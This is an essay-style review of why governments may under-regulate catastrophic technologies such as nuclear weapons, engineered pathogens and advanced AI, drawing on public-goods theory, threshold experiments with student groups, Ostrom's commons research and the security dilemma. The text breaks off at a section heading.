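# Why societies may fail to regulate catastrophic technologies: collective action and political incentives

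## The argument and the motives it names

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse, accident or loss of control could kill a large share of humanity or permanently damage civilisation. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear example, and engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are newer worries. Governments mostly regulate other dangerous things, such as aircraft and medicines, tolerably well. But some writers on politics, economics and AI think governments will regulate catastrophic technologies too little or too late, because the people who decide have strong reasons to press ahead.

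These writers differ in detail, but their shared argument has five premises. After each comes the section that tests it.

1. Some new technologies can cause catastrophe (*Technologies that were restrained*, which looks at the historical cases).
2. Preventing the catastrophe takes costly restraint by many parties (*Free riding on protection against catastrophe*).
3. Fear, greed, aggression and short-term reward are what mainly move those who decide (*Fear of rivals*, *Greed*, *Aggression* and *Short political horizons*).
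4. These motives favour development over restraint (*When restraint is in a rival's own interest*).
5. Existing institutions do not correct them (*Technologies that were restrained* again, then the two sections on domestic institutions and on agreements between rivals).

So regulation of these technologies will tend to be absent, late or weak.

Premise 1 is the least disputed. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) treats the growing power to both improve and damage the world as a recurring problem, raised by genetic engineering, nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as AI. The historian Michael Bess counts four planetary dangers: climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at roughly a tenth of the world's population and reserves "existential" for harms from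 which humanity never recovers. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, but no one would be left to study human extinction. People also tend to neglect catastrophes too rare to learn from, which the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the tragedy of the uncommons.

### Public goods and two games

Premise 2 rests on two basic ideas from economics, public goods and free riding. A public good is a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. A street lamp is one, since it lights the pavement for every passer-by, whoever paid for it. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, as a neighbour does who uses the lamp's light but never contributes. Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is also a public good. If one country gives up a dangerous technology and the world survives as a result,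 the countries that gave up nothing survive too.

Free riding is one kind of collective-action problem. In such problems, parties acting in their own interest produce a result that they all like less than one they could have reached together. How hard the problem is to solve depends on how each party ranks the possible outcomes, and two simple games describe the rankings that matter most here.

Two cafés on the same street are each deciding whether to open on Christmas Day. Both owners would like the day off, but a café that opens alone gets all the trade, and one that closes alone loses customers to its rival. So both open, split the day's small takings and miss Christmas. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, opening) whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated by closing.

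Suppose two householders share a damp wall. If both pay to treat their own side, the wall dries out, which is the best result for each. If only one pays, that householder has spent money and still has a damp wall, while the other gets a slight improvement for free. Each therefore wants to pay if the other does, but not otherwise. This is an assurance game, which some writers call a stag hunt.

| Outcome for one party (4 is best) | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
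|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 1 | 1 |

The two cases differ only in the order of the top two numbers, but they need quite different remedies. The café owners need someone to fine any owner who opens, whereas the householders only need to believe each other.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, draws on the economist Thomas Schelling to argue that the incentive to defect also grows with the number of parties, provided the private gain and total harm from each defection stay fixed and the harm falls on everyone. Suppose each defection earns the defector 10 and does 50 in harm, shared equally among all parties. With two parties, a defector bears 25 of the harm and loses by defecting, but with ten it bears only 5 and gains. If all ten defect for this reason, each gains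 10 but bears 50 in harm, ending up 40 worse off than if none had defected.

Whether the development of a catastrophic technology is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. Dasdan proved, with computer-checked proofs, that the dilemma's two inequalities are enough to make universal defection the only equilibrium when the parties play once. The proof is solid, but Dasdan says only that AI development has this structure when the payoff conditions hold. Dasdan also scores several problems on a rough index of severity, and the governance of transformative AI comes out worst, above climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs, though these scores are judgement calls. In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safe makes another less safe, so both arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis, on whom Dasdan draws, analysed this both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. Premise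 4 is much stronger if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma than if it is a stag hunt.

### Fear, greed and aggression

The phrase "fear, greed and aggression" seems to have no established source as an account of technology policy, though its parts appear separately. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, attributes racing by states and companies to perceived "geopolitical, security, or commercial interests", which is a similar list. The three words are vague enough to need definitions.

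In this argument, fear means the wish to escape harm or domination by a rival, as distinct from fear of the technology, which has the opposite effect. A government that fears engineered plague has a reason to ban the work, but if it fears that its neighbour is already doing the work, it also has a reason to start. David Sacks, speaking as President Trump's AI czar, expressed this fear of a rival in remarks that appear in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, saying that China would take advantage and win if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary regulations.

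*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses a hypothetical example to show how far fear of a rival can push people. Military leaders believe that building more autonomous weapons brings a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that not building them brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who consider the two outcomes equally bad will build the weapons. They would decide against it only if they thought losing control was at least about ten times as bad as losing the war. If their opponents reason the same way and also build the weapons, the combined chance of losing control is about 19 percent, assuming the two risks are independent.

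Greed is the wish for private gain, in money, market share or office, with little regard for the cost to others. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site on business ethics, describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who believed there was a 50 percent chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could keep building it, he said that in the meantime he got "a nice house and car". This is one man's remark, and the journalist Andrew Marantz thought greed was only one possible explanation for such trade-offs. The others were denial and ambition, since people are rarely remembered for choosing not to build something.

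Aggression is the wish to dominate others beyond what safety or profit requires. Bess points to a similar motive when he warns that nuclear weapons will threaten humanity's existence as long as nations compete for "power and dominance".

Lists of this kind are very old. In Thucydides' history of the Peloponnesian War, Athenian envoys explain to the Spartans why their city took and kept an empire. In the translation that the historian Bret Devereaux uses in his blog series *Collections* (2019), they cite "three of the greatest motives, fear, honor, and interest". Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), named three principal causes of quarrel: competition makes people attack for gain, distrust makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. Fear appears on all three lists, and greed roughly matches Thucydides' interest and Hobbes's gain. Aggression, however, does not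 match the remaining motive on the older lists, which is honour in Thucydides and reputation in Hobbes.

For Hobbes, all three motives lead people to attack others. Listing aggression beside fear and greed mixes a kind of behaviour with its causes. It also invites double counting, because a state that arms out of fear looks aggressive to its neighbours. The definition above is narrow for these reasons. Honour also covers more than the wish to dominate. A scientist can want to be first without wanting power over anyone. Honour sometimes favours restraint, since a government can win it by keeping a treaty and a researcher by refusing to build a weapon. Interest is likewise wider than greed. A minister who wants a new industry's taxes to pay for hospitals has an interest in that industry but need not be greedy.

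All three lists leave out curiosity. According to Keep the Future Human, an online essay about the race to build AI, until a few years ago curiosity and the desire to understand intelligence largely drove the field, and most researchers paid little attention to benefits or dangers. Short-term reward, which premise 3 adds to the three motives, is really a matter of how much weight people give the near term, not a separate motive. A greedy official who looked thirty years ahead, for example, might regulate quite strictly.

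A deeper disagreement concerns where the motives come from. The Globalist's *How States Act (and Feel) — and Why It Matters* blames the "hard-wired nature of states and their leaders", which often turns emerging technologies to national self-interest. The Athenian envoys blamed their position, saying that Sparta would have made itself just as hated had it kept the leadership. Hobbes is closer to the envoys. In the same chapter, he lists the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life among the passions that incline people to peace. On his account, much the same fear and appetite that start wars will keep the peace once a common power can punish whoever breaks it. If he is right, premise 3 does little to support the conclusion by itself, and the argument depends heavily on premise 5.

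### Competition and prohibition

Some versions of the argument hardly need bad motives. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) discussed superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. He held that if it can arrive, it will, even if every government understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In another version of the essay, he applied this to customs as well as laws. He also thought that any built-in rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model.

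Vinge offers this as reasoning and doesn't test it on any historical case. His argument also has a gap, because being first to something that destroys its owner is not an advantage. For the argument to work, each competitor must either believe they will escape the harm or mind coming second more than they mind the danger. Some do seem to think this way, but their beliefs can change.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, worked out a more careful mechanism in 2015, which he called "military–economic adaptationism". He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In his account, selection operates at different levels. Locally, people choose freely which technologies to use. But any way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so it faces economic competition, and most societies have eventually faced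 an armed neighbour too. If one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must follow or lose resources to it. Historians of technology had long said that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "military–economic competition" is what "forces us through". Wars can be rare, because people anticipate the pressure and act in advance.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, Japan lost the technology and did without it for roughly 200 years. In 1853, US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

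The Japanese case shows that a society's choice can last only as long as stronger outsiders allow it, but also that restraint can last two centuries, far longer than most people who want to slow a dangerous technology would ask for. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea protected Japan, and that a country like modern Britain does not choose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, though he thinks claims about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics. Since competitive pressure varies by place and period, a theory based on it cannot show that an outcome is inevitable.

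Statistical evidence supports part of the mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries take up new technology to avoid attack or coercion by others, and that competition among states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed this up. Their evidence covers adoption in general, mostly of technologies that threatened nobody's survival, so it is less informative about whether states skip safeguards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and concludes that sustained rivalry between groups favours technologies that make them more competitive, regardless of the effect on human welfare. One route it describes is regulatory arbitrage, in which development moves to countries with weaker oversight.

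### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulation can also come late for reasons unrelated to rivalry. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time they do, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, once planners had spread out the suburbs of American cities around the car, a dense centre for pedestrians became very hard to build.

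Self-interest makes technology harder to govern. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) says governance lags partly because developers know more than regulators and because interest groups lobby to keep whatever benefits them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a law paper, draws on recent books about governing technology to identify a "mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI.

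The Collingridge dilemma does not always hold. The builders of the atomic bomb knew what it would do before they tested it, so ignorance was not the obstacle to controlling it. Nor did control simply get harder with time. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) recounts that the first attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed, while test bans and a non-proliferation regime came later, when the weapons were far more entrenched. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct after a mistake. This is sensible for most technologies, but it helps little when the first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it.

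### What counts as failure, and how sure it is

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes that neither the race between AI companies nor the one between the United States and China is "in any meaningful sense regulated". *From AGI to ASI*, published the same month, lists regulatory measures already in force or under development, including evaluations before release, incident reporting, and European rules triggered by the amount of computing used in training. Both can be right because they use different standards. The argument needs a single standard, because without one its supporters can dismiss any law as too weak and its critics can call any law a success.

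On a workable definition, a society fails to regulate a catastrophic technology if, by the time the technology could cause a catastrophe, no binding rule limits the danger to the level the parties would choose if each could rely on the others to comply. The rule may not exist, may arrive after the dangerous capability does, as plainly happened with nuclear weapons, or may leave out the main actors or go unenforced. The absence of a disaster does not show that regulation succeeded, since a badly regulated world can be lucky. Nor is every risk a failure, because people may knowingly accept some danger for a large benefit. A weakness of this standard is that it is based only on the preferences of people alive now. If they agree to push a danger onto their grandchildren, they have not failed by this test, so anyone who counts future people will want a stricter one.

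The conclusion can be stated at different strengths, which writers often run together. The weakest version is that failure is *possible*. Hardly anyone denies this, and with stakes this high, the possibility alone may be enough to justify precautions. A stronger version is that failure is *likely*. The five premises support this version if they hold as general tendencies, and the main evidence for or against it is the record of how societies handled earlier dangerous technologies.

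The strongest version of the argument is that failure is inevitable. An essay in Quillette (2026) comes close to this, claiming that progress "inevitably" creates technologies with huge benefits and high risks of extinction, and that societies have always accepted long-term disaster in exchange for immediate success. Vinge wrote that human competitiveness would inevitably lead to the Singularity, his word for the runaway change that superhuman intelligence would bring. But he added that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and so make things go less badly. This matters because a technology that is certain to arrive could still be regulated. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, holds roughly this position. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and that they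 propose delaying it until 2040.

Anyone who claims that societies must always fail to regulate catastrophic technologies has to show that no institution could ever correct the motives behind the failure. A single clear case of restraint under real competition would refute that claim. The claim that failure is likely is harder to refute, partly because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of technologies. If societies had a 90 percent chance of adequately regulating each of ten technologies, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65 percent.

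## Free riding on protection against catastrophe

If premise 2 is true, preventing a catastrophe requires many parties to restrain themselves at some sacrifice, so each has a reason to leave the restraint to the others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He rejected, for large groups, political scientists' usual assumption that a group with a shared interest would act on it much as one person would. Someone who helps pay for a shared benefit bears the full cost of the contribution but gets only a small part of what it achieves. So a large group will usually fail to serve its common interest unless somebody forces the members to pay or gives them something private in return, as a trade union does when it offers its members cheap insurance.

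Olson allowed for exceptions. One member may gain so much from a collective good that it provides the good alone, and the rest ride free. Small groups also do better than large ones, which he thought partly explains why industries lobby so well. The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved a version of Olson's claim for countries. In a simple many-player prisoner's dilemma, only a "small" number of them can sustain full cooperation through a treaty that no outside power enforces. That number depends on the problem, and the limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

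The biologist Garrett Hardin told a similar story about overuse in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Herdsmen share a pasture. Each keeps the whole profit from any cow he adds, but they all share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this reasoning to human extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he called reductions in such risks global public goods, which markets may undersupply. He added in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet. Suppose a precaution costs the present generation 100 and saves that generation and each of the next nine an expected 60. The total benefit is 600, but the generation that pays loses 40. A world government could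 stop countries from free riding on each other and still reject the precaution, because future people cannot compensate the present generation.

### Whether safety is a commons

Catastrophic risk does not quite fit the term "tragedy of the commons", though people often describe it that way. Grass that one cow eats is gone for the others, whereas safety, like the light of a street lamp, does not run out as more people enjoy it. An owner who charges for grazing can save an overgrazed pasture, but nobody can charge for safety in the same way, because a country that does not pay is still protected.

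The comparison with a commons can work if the world can tolerate only so much dangerous research before a serious accident becomes likely. Each laboratory's experiments then use up part of a shared allowance, as cows use up grass, and a regulator could ration that allowance with licences. On this view, safety is a public good and the room for taking risks is a commons, but the incentive to free ride is the same under either description.

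A more serious mismatch is that Hardin's herdsmen can all see the bare patches in the grass, whereas countries and companies disagree about whether a technology is dangerous at all. Their opinions tend to follow their interests, as those of smokers and tobacco companies once did. Herdsmen can agree to fine each other for a harm they all acknowledge, but countries and companies that deny the harm will not vote for the fine.

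Very large losses can also weaken the case for free riding. A herdsman who holds back while the others overgraze is poorer for it, but a country that spends heavily to prevent its own destruction may be better off even if nobody helps. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, on certain assumptions about extreme outcomes, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett (2013) points out in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that, if so, every country should put its economy on a "climate war" footing whatever the others do, and there is no need for coordination, but countries do not behave this way. Weitzman's result depends on the assumption that ruin can be unboundedly bad. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this puts an infinite value on a life, though people accept small risks of death every day.

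When the loss is finite, a country's incentive to pay for protection depends heavily on its size. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it has far more reason than Luxembourg to pay for asteroid detection by itself, and it does pay for most of it.

### Total effort, weakest links and lone decisions

Asteroid detection also differs from emissions cuts in how separate efforts combine. Only the total matters for emissions, so a tonne cut by Chile helps as much as a tonne cut by China. For asteroids, one good telescope programme protects everyone, and a second, poorer one adds little. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, study a third case, in which the smallest contribution sets the level of protection for all. Their example, from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, is a low-lying island that floods when the sea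 rises above the lowest of the dykes its people have built.

Free riding makes little sense on Hirshleifer's island. A landowner who lets his dyke sink below the others floods his own fields as well as everyone else's, and one who builds higher than the lowest dyke wastes his money. Each wants to match the rest, as in the assurance game with the damp wall. If one landowner is too poor to build, the others have a selfish reason to pay for him. This is roughly why countries that got rid of polio long ago still fund vaccination in the last places where the virus circulates. Many real cases are less extreme. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, discuss "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort counts most but the others also help. Their examples of goods that fall between the pure types include disease control and defence against computer viruses.

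Protection against engineered pathogens looks much like a weakest-link good, because one careless laboratory could start a pandemic that a hundred careful ones could not stop. But the comforting part of the island story assumes that everyone wants to stay dry. If one government sees an advantage in dangerous work and thinks it can escape the consequences, it has no wish to match the others' restraint, which then protects them very little.

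A single party can also cause a catastrophe without free riding. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, gives the example of scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. They have to decide whether to publish, which might help others prepare defences or might help somebody build a weapon. Suppose that publishing is a mistake, and that each scientist independently has a 10 percent chance of judging it wise. If any one of five scientists can publish, the probability that it happens is about 41 percent, and with twenty it is about 88 percent. The most optimistic scientist effectively makes the decision, and in a large group that person is probably too optimistic.

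These figures assume that the scientists err independently. People who read the same papers and talk to each other tend to be wrong together, so the real increase is probably smaller. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group defer to the group's judgement, for instance by taking a vote. Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, since the most pessimistic member could then block something useful. The curse matters for the wider argument because well-meaning people who never meet can produce it, without any fear, greed or aggression.

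### How a known threshold changes the incentives

Suppose each of five countries can pay 1 for a precaution that gives all five a benefit of 0.4 each. If all five pay, each pays 1 and receives 2. But the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other four do, a country that stops paying saves 1 and loses only 0.4, so all five stop.

Now suppose that the precautions work only if all five countries pay, and that otherwise each country loses 10. A country that expects the other four to pay will pay as well, since paying 1 saves it from losing 10. It cannot free ride, because the precautions fail without its contribution. But as in any assurance game, it may doubt that the others will pay. If even one of them doesn't, its own money is wasted, so paying makes sense only if it puts the chance that all four will pay above 10 percent. If it assumes they decide independently, it needs to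 consider each only about 56 percent likely to pay. With 191 others, that figure rises to nearly 99 percent.

Suppose, finally, that nobody knows how much protection is enough. Countries can buy units of it for 1 each, and they escape the disaster only if the total reaches a threshold that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Each extra unit then cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A country that would lose 10 in the disaster saves an expected 0.1 by buying a unit for 1, so no country will buy any. With five countries, this is also best for the group, because a unit saves them only 0.5 in total. With twenty countries, a unit saves the group 2 but still saves its buyer only 0.1, so the free-rider problem returns. The disaster is as large as before, but countries now hold back because a single unit is unlikely to make the difference.

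Enough uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding disaster removes each country's incentive to buy more protection. If the possible thresholds span eight units, and the countries have already bought enough to reach that range, one more unit cuts the chance of disaster by an eighth. This is worth 1.25 to the country that buys it, which is more than the unit's cost of 1. Once the span exceeds ten units, another unit is worth less than 1, so no country wants to buy it.

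### Experiments with student groups

Several researchers have tested this reasoning with real money. In the best-known experiment, from 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot, without talking to the others. If the pot held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game. Of the ten groups that played each version, five reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

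The payoffs explain much of this apparent indifference to moderate risks. A player in a successful group who gives a fair share of €20 keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. So a group that cared only about money was right to ignore the target at 10 percent, and at 50 percent it did equally well on average either way. Only the groups facing a 90 percent risk clearly lost by failing, and half of them still failed. Barrett thinks the main reason is "almost surely" that the players could not communicate.

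Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg ran games in which players could announce their intentions (*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 2012). They found that fear of a known threshold made it virtually certain that groups would act together to avoid it, even when players did not know how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold lay.

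Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for where the collapse happens. They put 500 students into 50 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15. Players made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then chose once how many chips to buy. By the reasoning above, groups can cooperate only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than X / (c − b), where X is the loss to each player (€15), c is the price of an expensive chip (€1) and b is what a chip returns to its own buyer (€0.05). This comes to 15.8 chips.

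| Number of chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that did not contribute enough to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss, although its members could have ruled it out by spending €7 each. Players gave more than the zero that the theory predicts for wide ranges, so they were not wholly selfish, but many of them bought only the cheap chips.

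In both games the players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. In reality, scientists might narrow the range later, after the parties have got used to doing little. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a version of Milinski's game with pledges and 240 people at an Australian university. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

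Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold gave at least $120, but only three of ten did when it stayed uncertain. Four did after a rough warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and seven did after a precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132. With so few groups, even the difference between three and seven could be chance. Only two of the groups with the precise warning gave the $132 ($22 a head) that would have made them completely safe.

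More than one team has reported the basic finding. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that unknown thresholds reduce cooperation both when people must contribute to a shared benefit and when they must avoid exhausting a shared resource.

### From students to states

Students in Magdeburg with €31 at stake are in a different position from finance ministers. Barrett (2011), in *Avoiding dangerous climate change is possible*, commented on the early experiments that the real climate game has 192 countries rather than six players, and that catastrophe would cost each of us more than €40. He thought it also mattered that everyone in the early games knew that a threshold existed, where it was and how to avoid it. This knowledge makes cooperation much easier.

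These differences could make cooperation either easier or harder for governments than for the students. Higher stakes might make governments more careful. Governments can also negotiate for years, and Dasdan notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation if the parties are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. But many politicians doubt that AI or virus research could end in disaster, whereas no student doubted that the experimenter would take the money. A state that gives up a weapon may also become more exposed to attack, while a student who contributed lost only a few euros. And repeated dealings lose much of their value if the first serious failure leaves no chance to cooperate again.

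The experiments can isolate a cause because they keep the players and the average threshold the same and change only how much people know about the threshold's location. Behaviour changes sharply as a result, which is good evidence that the incentive affects real people in roughly the way the theory describes. The experiments are poor evidence about how often states will cooperate, however, so "eight out of ten" is not a forecast for treaties.

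Experiments that let players communicate are a little more encouraging. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that letting players share their mood and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups, though it did not sway determined free riders. But communication may raise pledges more than contributions. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game in which Barrett and a colleague copied the Paris Agreement's design, under which countries make voluntary pledges and review each other's efforts. The prospect of naming and shaming led players to set higher goals and pledge more, but they contributed barely more than players who did not face it.

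### When countries succeed

*Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses this kind of game theory to explain why countries avert some catastrophes and not others. Barrett argues that rational governments may guarantee a catastrophe even though they could avoid it and would all be better off if they did. In his 2013 theory, countries succeed when they know the threshold for catastrophe and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. A treaty then only has to coordinate their actions. When the threshold is uncertain, a treaty has to make countries act against their own interest, which requires enforcement. Barrett said in a talk that the international system is "very good at coordination" but "very bad at enforcement".

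His 2013 article shows how such a treaty could hold, using Milinski's game with six countries in place of six students. Each country agrees to pay 20 of its 40. If one leaves the treaty, the other five cut their combined payments to 84, so the country that left has to pay the remaining 36 of the 120 needed. It pays because it would otherwise face a 90 percent chance of losing everything. No country leaves, because each knows it would keep only 4 instead of 20.

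This relies on the five being able to commit themselves first. Suppose instead that the quitter moves first and convincingly refuses to pay anything. The other five can then save themselves by paying 24 each, which leaves each with 16, much better than the 4 they could expect after a failure. So they pay, and the quitter keeps its 40. Barrett defends his assumption by arguing that international law treats treaties as binding on those who join them, but that may not be enough against a large country that is willing to gamble.

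The 2016 article also applies the approach to drug resistance, nuclear arms control and the millennium bug, a date fault that threatened to disrupt computers at the start of 2000. The bug was among the easiest of these problems because everybody knew the exact deadline, and a country that repaired its own computers protected mainly itself. Most catastrophic technologies pose harder problems. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its makers lose control of it, or how much risky virus research can be done before a virus escapes.

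Governments can still agree on a limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Climate negotiators did something similar in 2009 when they settled on 2°C of warming. But as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, scientists had not identified 2°C as the point where warming becomes dangerous, and within a year the negotiators were discussing 1.5°C. A government that suspects a limit is arbitrary has little reason to fear exceeding it slightly, unless other governments will punish it for doing so. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none, since people in experiments contribute more when they know that some threshold exists.

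Dannenberg and Barrett (2018) conclude in *Cooperating to avoid catastrophe* that knowing about a dangerous tipping point is unlikely to produce enough cooperation by itself, but that changing institutions can alter behaviour substantially. Their 2014 paper gives the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a good example of such a change.

Some political scientists doubt that free riding explains inaction even on climate change, the textbook case. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that whether governments adopt climate policies depends little on what other countries do. They think domestic fights between those who would gain from a policy and those who would lose explain the record at least as well as free riding does. If they are right, a perfect treaty might change less than Barrett hopes, because a government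 whose coal industry has blocked action would still face that industry. On their account, countries still have an incentive to free ride, but inaction by many countries at once is weak evidence that free riding caused it.

### Commons that users govern

Hardin thought that commons needed either private owners or coercion by the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many that had survived for centuries with neither. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him an incentive to enforce it. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for the fishing spots and then moved one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best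 ones. Anyone who took another fisher's spot would be confronted by the person whose turn it was. Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons.

Ostrom also studied commons that failed and compared them with those that lasted. The successful ones tended to have clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, a say for users in making those rules, and cheap ways to settle disputes. They also had monitoring for cheating, and penalties that started mild and grew heavier if the cheating continued. Outside governments left users free to organise.

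People do not always set up these arrangements when they can. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) tested one of Ostrom's principles in the laboratory. In the experiment, 96 percent of groups agreed on a plan to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third created any penalties. Those that did conserved more, with a median of about 398 tokens compared with 358 for the rest.

Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that people with a shared resource must always ruin it, but it is less clear how far it applies to rival states or companies. The villagers of Törbel knew each other, expected their grandchildren to be neighbours, could see how many cows went up the hill, and could adjust their rules after a bad season. Rival states keep secrets from each other and change governments every few years. Some groups working in rival countries are more like Ostrom's villages, such as biologists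 who study the same family of viruses and review each other's papers. They may govern themselves quite well, but they do not control the ministries that fund them.

In her later work on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and groups of countries could each do something useful without waiting for a global agreement. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2020) gives this some theoretical support, with a model in which players who can join several overlapping coalitions contribute more than players in a single one. The approach suits problems that depend on total effort, such as climate change, where one coalition's emissions cuts still help if another coalition makes none. It offers much less protection against a danger that one laboratory or government can release alone.

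## Fear of rivals

A government that fears a rival may build a dangerous technology itself in case the rival gets it first, whereas one that free rides leaves the danger for others to deal with. Two governments can push each other into building it even if neither wants anything the other has.

### The security dilemma

John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named this problem the security dilemma. Groups that live side by side under no common authority each have to worry that another will attack. When one gathers power to protect itself, the others feel less safe and do the same, so none ever has enough. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, noted that people at home can usually protect themselves without starting such a spiral, since bars on the windows don't threaten the neighbours. But the navy Britain needed before 1914 to protect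 its shipping could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

The security dilemma arises only if both sides would settle for being left alone. If one of them wants conquest, the other's fear is justified. Outsiders struggle to tell the two situations apart because hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts, as *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) points out. Knowing that a rival is peaceful today is also little comfort, because its next leader might not be.

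The dilemma is worse for a state that stands to lose more if it holds back and its rival doesn't. A state that could survive that mistake can wait to see what its rival does. In 1949 and 1950, American officials and scientists argued over whether the United States was in that position as they decided whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, they also argued that nobody could persuade other countries to forgo the weapon unless the United States did so first. Advocates replied that forgoing it meant becoming a second-class power at best. One warned that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". President Truman sided with the advocates in January 1950.

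### Offence, defence and telling them apart

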